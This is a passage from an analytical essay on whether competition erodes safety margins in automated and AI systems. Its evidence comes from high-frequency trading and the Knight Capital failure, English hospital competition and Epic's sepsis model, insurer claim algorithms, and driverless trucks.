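*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) compares 16 high-speed trading firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. It measures a firm's speed by how soon the firm could send a new order after another trader accepted one of its quotes.

A firm's revenue depended on its speed relative to other firms, not its absolute speed. The median firm took in 6,990 Swedish kronor a day, while a firm at the 90th percentile took in 61,354, nearly nine times as much. The fastest firms earned no more on each krona they traded, but they captured more trades. Better management might make a firm both faster and more profitable, so Baron and colleagues also looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections and only some firms got faster. Firms that rose in the speed ranking did better afterward than firms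 that fell.

Being slow therefore cost firms money, but it usually didn't put them out of business. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 to about 10 millionths of a second. Firms outside the top five got no faster in five years, yet many of them kept trading. The median firm still earned an estimated 9% a year before costs. Some firms seem to have used their computers to analyze news or prices better instead of competing on speed.

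Newcomers were typically slower than established firms, earned less and were more likely to leave. Firms that never entered because they expected to be too slow don't appear in the study, so the need for speed may do more to keep new firms out than to close existing ones. A firm that stops trading Swedish stocks may carry on elsewhere, so an exit is not necessarily a business failure.

### When safety checks take time

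None of these studies measures whether hurrying makes trading software less safe. The best evidence on that question concerns the checks that brokers run on their customers' orders. A customer usually needs a broker's permission to trade on an exchange, and the broker is legally responsible for the orders. A broker's software can check that an order is not absurdly large or badly priced, but checking delays the order slightly. By 2010, some brokers let customers send orders straight to exchanges with no checks, a practice known as "naked" access.

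When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock trading, banned naked access, it cited an estimate that the practice accounted for 38% of US share trading. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

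The SEC also thought that, without a ban, some brokers that had refused to offer naked access because of the risk "could be compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it. This was a forecast, and those brokers were still in business without offering it. But the forecast is unusually direct support for the view that competition erodes safety margins, because it comes from a regulator that had consulted the industry about a particular safeguard.

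The rule, which took effect in 2011, requires brokers to check every order before it reaches an exchange and to block orders that would exceed preset limits. The SEC accepted that this would slow trading and might limit some smaller firms' algorithmic trading. But if profits depend on a firm's rank, as Baron and colleagues found, a delay that applies to everyone costs much less than one that a careful broker imposes only on itself. Brokers can still compete to run the checks faster.

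### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule was already in force when Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on the morning of August 1, 2012. Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the failure back nine years.

Knight's software split each large customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003, Knight stopped using one of the software's functions, called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would send orders without stopping if it was ever turned on.

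In 2012, the New York Stock Exchange prepared to launch a program for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

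At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, the day the program began, Knight's systems started sending automatic emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled." Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account that had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Its monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

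Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the system was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers then started running Power Peg too. In 45 minutes, Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, according to the SEC (2013) announcement of the case. The settlement gives the figure as 4 million completed trades. Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It merged with another trading firm the following July. The SEC fined it $12 million in the first case under the 2010 rule.

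### Was competition to blame?

The SEC faulted Knight's controls but did not say that competition had weakened them. The claim that competition was to blame is therefore an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed.

The SEC had approved the exchange's program on July 3, only 29 days before it began. Gandel (2012), in *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*, reported that the exchange wanted the program to win back trading it had lost to Knight and others, so Knight had a commercial reason to be ready on the first day. The exchange had also made 35 changes to its trading rules that year, and some experts told Gandel that firms could no longer keep up.

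But exchange officials said they had published the details the previous October, and that Knight had successfully tested the system. Knight's rivals faced the same deadline and seem to have had no similar trouble. The deadline also can't explain why Knight left a broken function on its servers for seven years. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly using test data in live trading. It fixed that problem but didn't review its other controls.

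Better controls would also have been cheap. When the SEC proposed its rule, the industry's highest estimate for the necessary systems was a little over $2 million a year. At $2 million a year, the systems would pay for themselves if they prevented one loss like Knight's every 230 years. That leaves out trades lost to delay, but having a second technician check the installation would not have slowed any trades. Since Knight bore almost all of the loss itself, it already had a strong financial reason to be careful. Its managers more likely underestimated the risk than judged it worth taking to keep up with rivals.

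### What carries over to AI

Knight's software followed instructions that programmers had written, and a test in 2005 could have revealed the fault. An AI system trained on data may have no faulty line of code to find. It can also pass many tests and then fail in a situation that none of them covered. So Knight's failure is poor evidence about how often AI systems fail.

The Knight case is better evidence about what happens after a fast system goes wrong, whatever the cause. Knight's staff were watching and could see there was a problem, but they could not work out what it was before the firm had lost a great deal of money. A person who can only review trades afterward is therefore a weak safeguard for a system that makes thousands of them a second. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would have helped even if nobody understood Power Peg, and so would a check that compared outgoing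 orders with the orders customers had sent in. Both would work equally well on a learned system.

Undoing a change can also be dangerous. Removing the new code made Knight's losses worse because the older code was broken. A firm that plans to switch off a failing AI system and return to its old system needs to know that the old one still works.

### Trading halts and batch auctions

Limits on each broker's orders don't help when many firms' programs react badly to one another. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered. Exchanges then began to pause trading for five minutes in any large stock whose price had moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they switched to a system of price bands, which pauses trading in a stock if its price gets stuck at the edge of its band.

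A halt gives people time to review what their software is doing, and no firm falls behind by stopping, because its rivals have to stop too. But halts depend on price moves, not on a firm's losses. The SEC reported that prices moved by more than 10% in 37 of the 154 stocks that Knight traded by mistake, so halts triggered by moves of that size would have left Knight free to keep trading most of them.

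Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a change that would remove most of the reward for speed. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and carries out all the trades at a single price. A firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster than its rivals gains only if the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second before the cutoff, which would happen about one time in 10,000. The rest of the time, all the snipers' orders reach the same auction, and the snipers have to outbid one another, which pushes the price toward what the share is worth.

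In the adoption condition, batch auctions would reduce the cost of being late. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues also argued that the auctions would make small flash crashes less likely, because continuous markets are designed as if computers were infinitely fast. An interval of a tenth of a second between auctions would give software more time to run safety checks, but it is still far too short for a person to approve a trade.

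By 2021, regulators had not broadly agreed on whether to act, according to Aquilina and colleagues. Several exchanges had proposed "speed bumps," which slightly delay some orders, and regulators had to rule on some of these proposals one by one. The few firms that win most of the races also have good reason to defend the present system.

### When every firm's AI finds the same pattern

Newer AI systems help firms predict prices over days or months, where a few millionths of a second matter much less. A fund that uses AI this way can still have a person approve its trades. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial markets, three-quarters of financial firms used AI, but they described only 2% of its uses as fully autonomous. The survey covered all of finance, not just trading, and AI has improved a great deal since.

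Regulators have worried more about firms acting alike. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms with similar AI models could take similar positions and make a crisis worse by reacting to it in the same way. The Committee was describing a possibility and did not measure whether this had already happened.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, a paper from May 2026, model how such similarity could also destroy the profits that attract firms to AI. When an AI system finds a pattern that predicts prices, the fund trades on it, and its trades help to erase the pattern. The more funds that find it, the faster it disappears. The time *h* that a pattern takes to lose half its value is

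*h* = ln 2 / (*θ* + *δ*),

where *θ* is the monthly rate at which the pattern would fade without AI and *δ* is the extra rate due to AI trading. The extra rate rises with the number of funds that use AI and with how similar their predictions are. Meng and Chen set *θ* at 0.012, and ln 2 is about 0.693, so without AI a pattern would lose half its value in about 58 months. If *δ* is 0.0265, this takes only 18 months.

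Meng and Chen describe 18 months as the current figure, but they took it from estimates of how quickly recent patterns have faded and then calculated *δ* from it. The match therefore does not test the model, and something other than AI could have made the patterns fade faster.

The model's main result is a "Red Queen equilibrium," in which funds get no net gain from AI but would lose by giving it up. Suppose that AI earns a fund 5 million dollars a year and costs 5 million a year to run. Human analysts would earn the fund 1 million after costs, but a manager who dropped AI while other funds kept it would suffer a loss of reputation that the manager values at 3 million. The manager compares 0 with −2 million and keeps the AI. If dropping AI did not harm the manager's reputation, the manager would go back to the analysts and the fund would be 1 million better off.

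These figures are invented, but reputation matters in the model too. Meng and Chen prove that the equilibrium exists whenever managers' concern for their careers is above a certain level. So in this version, funds may keep using AI for the same reasons that managers copy one another, even if no rival is taking their business. They also describe a version that unfolds over time, in which a fund that stops improving its AI falls behind funds that continue, which is closer to forced adoption.

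The model also assumes that there is only one risky asset to trade. Each AI prediction is assumed to be more precise than a person's, but AI systems share some of their errors, while people's errors are independent. Meng and Chen argue that funds can't escape by looking for different patterns, because they mostly have the same data and quickly copy each other's discoveries. Funds with data that others can't get could go on making money from AI.

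The evidence is also weaker than the paper's figures suggest. Meng and Chen report that investors' portfolios became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024, but this comes from a simulation that they adjusted to resemble real filings. They also use the 2010 flash crash to illustrate the danger of similar AI systems, assuming that AI's share of the market that year was about 70%. That figure counts all algorithmic trading, although elsewhere they define AI adoption as using AI to make predictions and say it passed 60% in 2021 or later. The flash crash is good evidence that automated traders can worsen a fall in prices, but it happened before most funds used the kind of AI in the model.

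## Who sees the errors and who pays: evidence from healthcare

Knight Capital noticed its error within minutes and bore almost all of the loss. When a hospital makes an error, the patient suffers most of the harm and may never learn of it. Healthcare is therefore a good place to test whether competition lowers quality that buyers can't see. Economists tested this in England well before hospitals used much AI.

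### Two reforms in England

The National Health Service (NHS) pays for nearly all hospital care in England out of taxes, and patients pay nothing. In 1991, the government made public hospitals compete for contracts from local health authorities and some family doctors, who bought care on patients' behalf. These buyers negotiated prices with hospitals and could compare prices and waiting times, but they knew little about how well each hospital treated people. The government did not publish death rates for individual hospitals until 1999.

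*Competition and quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) measured hospital quality by the share of heart attack patients who died. These patients are a fair test because English ambulances take them to the nearest hospital, so a hospital can't improve its figures by attracting healthier ones. The government promoted competition until 1995, then played it down, and discouraged it after 1997. If competition affected deaths, the gap in death rates between hospitals with many rivals and those with few should have widened and then narrowed.

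An earlier version of the paper (2003) measured competition by counting rival hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. Death rates were higher where competition was stronger, and the gap was widest around 1995. Over the whole period, competition raised death rates by more than better medical technology lowered them. But waiting times got shorter. Propper and colleagues concluded that hospitals facing competition had cut quality that buyers couldn't see in order to shorten waiting times, which buyers could see.

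Heart attacks are only part of what hospitals treat. According to the 2003 version, hospitals may have neglected emergency patients while improving planned operations, for which buyers shopped around, so overall quality could even have risen. *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2000) had also found more deaths where competition was stronger, but the effect was small. It compared hospitals at a single point in time, so it could not show what happened as the policy changed.

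In 2006, the government brought competition back under different rules. Patients could now choose among several hospitals, with help from their family doctor. The government fixed the price of each treatment, so hospitals could no longer compete on price. A new booking system showed waiting times, and from 2007 a website also gave death and infection rates.

Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, compared 162 hospitals in 2003, before the reform, and in 2007, after it. They measured how concentrated each hospital's market was, meaning how far a few hospitals dominated it. Heart attack death rates were higher in less concentrated markets before the reform and lower in those markets afterward. After the reform, a 10% fall in concentration went with a 2.46% fall in the death rate, or about a third of a percentage point on an average of 13.2%. Hospitals with more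 rivals did not spend more to achieve this. The same method showed no effect between 2001 and 2003, before the reform, so an existing trend is unlikely to explain the result.

In the published version, survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016). *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) also found that heart attack deaths fell faster in competitive areas after 2006.

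The finding is less secure than two agreeing studies might suggest. Without adjustments for patients' ages and other differences, Gaynor and colleagues' main estimate falls by more than half and is no longer statistically significant. *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test with individual patients' records from 2002 to 2010, accounting for the type of heart attack, and found no significant effect on deaths from heart attacks or strokes.

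Deaths after hip fractures did fall, by 0.62 percentage points compared with an average of 3.5%. This is where competition would be most likely to improve care, because the department that repairs a broken hip usually also does planned hip replacements, often with the same staff, and competition for those operations had grown a great deal.

| | 1990s | After 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Mostly negotiated | Fixed by the government |
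| Who chose the hospital | Health authorities and some family doctors | Patients, with their family doctor |
| What they knew about quality | Waiting times, but little else | Waiting times, then death and infection rates |
| Waiting times where competition was stronger | Shorter | No clear difference |
| Heart attack deaths where competition was stronger | Higher | Lower in two studies, no clear difference in a third |

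### Fixed prices or better information?

The second reform fits Dewatripont and Tirole's exception, in which prices are fixed and competition makes firms give customers more of what they want. Some American evidence is consistent with this. New Jersey stopped regulating hospital prices in 1992, while New York kept its rules. Heart attack deaths then rose in New Jersey relative to New York, according to research that Gaynor and Town's *Competition in Health Care Markets* (2014) describes.

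*Competition among health care providers* reports that competition tends to improve quality where regulators set prices. Where markets set prices, studies have found better quality, worse quality and no change about equally often.

The English reforms can't show how much fixed prices mattered, because the government also changed who chose the hospital and what information they had. Prices in the 1990s also weren't entirely free. The rules required hospitals to charge their average cost, though Propper, Burgess and Green doubted that hospitals did so for each specialty.

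In the 1990s, waiting times improved while heart attack care got worse. Prices alone don't explain this, but information does, because buyers could see only the waiting times. This is close to Baland and Ferroni's model, in which competition reduces care because customers can't tell careful firms from careless ones. If hospitals treat AI the same way, those under competitive pressure will choose systems that shorten waits or cut costs, and will spend less on testing for errors that patients don't notice.

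### How a weak sepsis alert reached hundreds of hospitals

A sepsis alert is the best-known case of a hospital AI system spreading before outsiders had tested it. Each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% rise in deaths, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). In 2018, Epic, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis and alerted staff when the score was high. The model only gave advice, so hospitals that used it weren't delegating decisions, but they still had to decide whether to rely on it without knowing its error rate.

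*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system. The study measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the study found 0.63.

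Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) note in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that, at the usual setting, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were right. About 7% of the Michigan hospitalizations involved sepsis, or about 70 in every 1,000. Among 1,000 patients, the model would have flagged about 190, including 23 of the 70 with sepsis, and missed the other 47.

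Other hospitals got similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies and found an average score of 0.65.

Some of the gap between Epic's figures and everyone else's comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic used billing codes, which one of the Michigan researchers called imprecise in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also treated an antibiotic order as a warning sign, but a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection.

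Epic replied that the researchers had left out the fine-tuning a hospital should do before using the model (MedCity News, 2021). It also said sepsis deaths had fallen by 22% at one health system that used the model and by 7% at another. Hospitals may improve their sepsis care in other ways when they introduce an alert, so we can't tell from these figures how many lives the model saved.

### Did rival hospitals drive adoption?

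Hospitals had reasons other than competition to adopt the alert. The Michigan researchers pointed to light federal regulation and to how easily a hospital could add the model to its existing records software, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. At the time, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's software. The health news site STAT found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*.

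A national survey also suggests that suppliers affect hospitals' use of AI more than rivals do. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzed answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025, about 81% of which used AI. After adjustment for other differences, hospitals with Epic's records software were 17 percentage points more likely to use AI than those with other software. Urban hospitals, which usually have more rivals nearby, were no more likely to use it than rural ones.

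Hospitals with the highest operating margins were 11 percentage points more likely to use AI than the rest. If competition were the main force, Shleifer's argument suggests they would be less likely to use it, because they can best afford not to. Among hospitals that used AI, for-profit ones also reported about four fewer uses than government ones.

These comparisons are a rough test of forced adoption. Being in a city is a crude measure of competition, and a hospital may compete through AI without being short of money. The most common use of AI was writing notes from recordings of appointments, and the survey didn't cover whether any AI decisions took effect without approval. Still, a hospital that waited to adopt the sepsis alert would probably have lost few patients, since few people choose a hospital for its alert software.

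### What hospitals test now

Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems that had each tuned it first. The new model scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the old one in all four.

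False alarms were still common. When the researchers set the model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The alert threshold needed to catch 60%, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 14 in one health system and 37 in another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new model, although nobody had published a test of it across several outside health systems. More than 100 organizations still used the old model four years after the Michigan results. Competition for patients evidently did not push them to replace it quickly.

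But hospitals have started testing more. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that, among hospitals using machine learning (software that learns from data), the share that checked the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. The share that checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. If competition were eroding safety margins across the industry, these shares should have fallen. However, hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a hospital could count a quick check as an evaluation. In 2024, about four in ten of these hospitals did not report monitoring their models after introducing them.

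### Recalls of AI medical devices

Companies that sell AI medical devices in the US, such as software that reads scans, generally need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most get it by showing that their device is similar to one already on the market, which usually doesn't require a new trial on patients.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covered 950 devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation (tests of how well they worked on patients). Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls.

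The researchers suggested that investors may push public companies to launch too early. That is possible, but public companies also tend to be larger and sell to more hospitals, so more people could find a fault. A device that hardly anyone uses may never be recalled, however bad it is. Pressure from investors also differs from pressure from rivals, since investors can be impatient with a monopolist too.

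The missing trials don't prove there was a race either, because a company with no competitors could also legally skip them. But when companies are competing, one that voluntarily runs a trial reaches the market later than one that doesn't. To measure how much this matters, researchers could compare devices that several companies were racing to launch with similar devices that only one was developing, much as Hill and Stein did with proteins.

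### Insurers and hospitals against each other

US health insurers often refuse to pay for treatment they consider unnecessary, and some use algorithms to help decide. In 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months using such an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the report is accurate, the doctors' review was a formality, and Cigna had in effect delegated the decisions to the algorithm.

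Later that year, families of patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer. They alleged that it had relied on an algorithm called nH Predict to stop paying for nursing care that elderly patients still needed. UnitedHealth denied that the tool made coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several claims but let others proceed, including breach of contract.

Most firms lose something when their AI makes an error, but an insurer that wrongly refuses to pay keeps the money unless someone objects, and few people do. The health research group KFF studied Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance program for older people. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of refusals to approve care in advance. They won at least part of what they wanted in 81.7% of those appeals, but nobody knows how many of the refusals that went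 unappealed were wrong.

The true share is probably well below 81.7%, because people tend to appeal when they have a strong case, and some win only after their doctor sends missing paperwork. The figures also include refusals that involved no algorithm.

Hospitals now use their own AI to deal with insurers. In the survey that Richwine and colleagues analyzed, 30% used it to write requests for advance approval, and 45% used it to suggest billing codes, which affect how much the insurer pays.

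Insurers and hospitals can end up in a race to adopt AI. Suppose that an insurer spends $1 million on a system that cuts its payments to a hospital by $5 million, and the hospital spends $1 million on one that raises them by $5 million. The two effects cancel out, so each side has wasted $1 million. But if either gave up its system alone, it would end up $4 million worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the pressure to adopt comes from the firm that pays or receives the money, rather than from a rival for the same customers.

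Many of the errors in this race harm patients. A patient may wait weeks for treatment while the insurer and hospital argue over a refusal, or go without it if nobody appeals. Hospitals in the poorest areas were 6 percentage points less likely to use AI, so their patients may get less help in contesting a refusal. When the hospital's system overcharges, the insurer pays first but can pass the cost on through higher premiums.

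Competition between insurers could make wrongful refusals more common. People can compare premiums before they choose an insurer, but they can't easily find out how often it will refuse care they need. Buyers in England had a similar problem in the 1990s. Comparing refusals in markets with many insurers and markets with few would help show whether competition has the same effect here.

Regulators have mostly responded by requiring human judgment, which achieves little if reviewers stop paying attention. Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances instead of relying on an algorithm alone. A California law that took effect in 2025 allows only doctors and other licensed professionals to refuse coverage on medical grounds.

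### Why Utah can go slowly

A pilot in Utah shows that a company can also delegate medical decisions in stages. In October 2026, the state began letting Nolla Health's AI system prescribe acne treatments to people who had not seen a doctor (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The doctor's role shrinks as the pilot treats more patients.

| Patients | What a physician does |
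|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterward |
| Later patients | Checks a weekly sample |

Delegation therefore starts only after the first 100 patients. Nolla can wait because it needs the state's approval, and a rival can't lawfully get ahead by skipping that step. In the adoption condition, the loss from being late is therefore small. Hospitals needed no such permission to switch on the sepsis alert.

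The possible harm is also small, because the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Patients can usually see whether a treatment is working or causing a rash. Paying a doctor to approve 100 acne prescriptions costs little, so Nolla has less reason to object to the checks than a hospital that has to review thousands of decisions a day.

But 500 patients are too few to reveal rare errors. If one prescription in 1,000 caused a serious reaction, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among the first 500. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but not for a drug that can kill. Utah also lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions, and mistakes with these drugs can do more harm and take longer to notice.

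## How reliable is reliable enough: evidence from freight and warehouses

Waiting until an AI system makes almost no serious errors can also lead to deaths, because people keep making errors in the meantime. About 35,000 people died on US roads in 2015. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a 2016 speech in which Mark Rosekind, a road safety official, asked how many more would die while the country waited for perfect vehicles. Delay adds deaths if driverless vehicles are even slightly safer than human drivers, and it also slows their improvement if they get better through use.

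Logistics is a good test of this argument. It has many firms, most of which earn only a few cents on each dollar of sales, so a firm that turns down a cheaper method may not last long.

### How waiting can cost lives

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares two policies for driverless vehicles. One allows them on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. The researchers simulated road deaths under many combinations of assumptions, and early release saved more lives in the long run than waiting in every combination. It could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

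A much simpler example, with invented figures, shows where the saved lives come from. Suppose that if people did all the driving, crashes would kill 35,000 people a year. Driverless vehicles do 10% of all driving in the first ten years after their release and 40% in the next ten. If they are released now, they are 10% safer than human drivers in the first decade and, if they keep improving, 75% safer in the second. The alternative is to wait ten years and release them when they are 75% safer.

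| Policy | Lives saved, years 1–10 | Lives saved, years 11–20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, and they keep improving | 3,500 | 105,000 | 108,500 |
| Release now, and they never improve | 3,500 | 14,000 | 17,500 |
| Wait ten years | 0 | 26,250 | 26,250 |

Being 10% safer saves few lives. Nearly all the benefit of early release comes in the second decade, when much better vehicles are in wide use. If the vehicles never improve after release, waiting saves more people.

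The argument therefore depends on vehicles learning things on the road that they could not learn otherwise. But a truck can learn them with a trained driver ready to take over, since it meets the same traffic and collects the same data as a truck with nobody on board. Having to pay the driver gives the developer a reason to stop using one, but the lives saved by learning are a reason to put vehicles on the road, not necessarily to let them drive unsupervised.

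The argument also depends on knowing the error rate. If a developer thinks its vehicles are 10% safer than human drivers but they are actually 10% more dangerous, the first decade in the example brings 3,500 additional deaths instead of saving 3,500 lives. A bad early crash can also set back adoption, as Cruise found in San Francisco.

The people who die in early crashes are also not the people whom later vehicles save, and other drivers on the road are not asked whether they accept the risk. About two-thirds of the people killed in large-truck crashes were in cars and other passenger vehicles, and only about one in six were in the truck, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

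### Two standards that disagree

Kalra and Groves compared vehicles with human drivers. Comparing harm with savings instead could allow much deadlier trucks.

About 1.8 people die for every 100 million miles that large trucks travel in the US. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so these deaths cost about 23 cents a mile. A driver's pay and benefits come to about $1 a mile, according to the American Transportation Research Institute. Suppose a driverless system costs 50 cents a mile, saving 50 cents. If twice as many people died per mile with driverless trucks, the extra deaths would cost about 23 cents a mile, still less than the saving.

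If we count only deaths, delegating to these trucks would not be premature as defined earlier, even though they would be twice as deadly, which few regulators would accept.

### Who runs trucks without a driver

Mogg (2026) reports in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* that some autonomous trucks on Texas highways have no backup driver. Aurora Innovation, the leading developer, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (Transport Topics, 2026) reports that the company planned to expand to ten routes after testing one from Fort Worth to Phoenix. That trip is about 1,000 miles, farther than one driver may legally go without a long rest, so removing the driver saves time as well as wages.

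| Company | Where it operates | Is a person aboard? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, newest trucks | Southern US highways | No, since July 2026 |
| Kodiak | Oil-field sites, hauling sand | No |
| Kodiak | Dallas to Houston | Yes, but it plans to remove the observer by the end of 2026 |
| Volvo, using Aurora's system | Customers' freight | Yes, until early 2027 under its current plan |
| Aurora and Kodiak | Tests in California | Yes, by law |

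These fleets are small. Aurora had 25 trucks in July 2026 and expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year (Transport Topics, *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*, 2026). Kodiak had ten driverless trucks at one customer, Atlas Energy Solutions, when Heavy Duty Trucking reported the company's third-quarter results. Kodiak's highway trucks were finishing the Dallas–Houston run without the observer taking control (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026). Volvo began carrying a customer's freight in Texas with a system from Waabi, another developer (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas*, 2026).

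Before its 2025 launch, Aurora published a report on its safety methods and said it had completed a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. By then its trucks had driven about three million miles with a person at the wheel. Kodiak has publicized a top score for safe driving from Nauto, which makes driver-safety software. Such a score is at best indirect evidence about fatal crashes.

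No regulator had to approve Aurora's safety case. Texas has since passed a law that requires companies to get state authorization, largely by certifying that their vehicles can obey traffic laws and stop safely if the system fails. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described the law after one Waymo robotaxi in the state tried to enter a carpool lane the wrong way and another drove into floodwater. Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles over the floodwater incident.

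California is stricter. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state lifted its ban on testing heavy autonomous trucks only in April 2026 and still requires a safety driver behind the wheel. The Teamsters union has sued to repeal even these rules, arguing that the state did not properly weigh the risk to other road users. By contrast, the federal Department of Transportation set out a path in October 2026 from limited to broader use of automated vehicles, including trucks, according to *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

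### Did rivals force anyone to remove the driver?

A few weeks after Aurora's launch, the truck maker Paccar asked the company to put observers back in the cabs. Aurora agreed, but later bought trucks from another manufacturer, International, and fitted them with its own system. Aurora (2026) announced in July that these trucks were on the road with nobody behind the wheel.

So a cautious supplier lost some sales to another, much as the case for forced adoption predicts. But the sales were tiny, and so far Paccar seems able to wait. It still says it isn't ready to take drivers out of its trucks, and it is still working with Aurora on the next generation.

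Being first has not protected developers either. TuSimple sent a truck along an Arizona highway with nobody aboard in December 2021, and left the US market about two years later. In 2022, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that former employees worried the company was risking safety in its rush to market. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) lists other early developers that failed or gave up, including Starsky Robotics, Locomation and Embark. Uber and Waymo dropped their truck projects.

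Developers may feel more pressure from their need for funding than from their rivals. Aurora lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, so it depends on investors who expect progress. Trucking companies that buy these systems don't face that pressure. Only a few dozen driverless trucks are on the highways, so a company that has waited to buy is unlikely to have lost much freight to them.

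### What 440,000 miles can prove

Aurora had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to Paxton. Most of those miles had an observer aboard, though Aurora counts them as driverless. They are too few to show much about the risk of fatal crashes.

Let *r* be the average number of fatal crashes per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is about *e*⁻ʳⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on *r* at the value that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

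*e*⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

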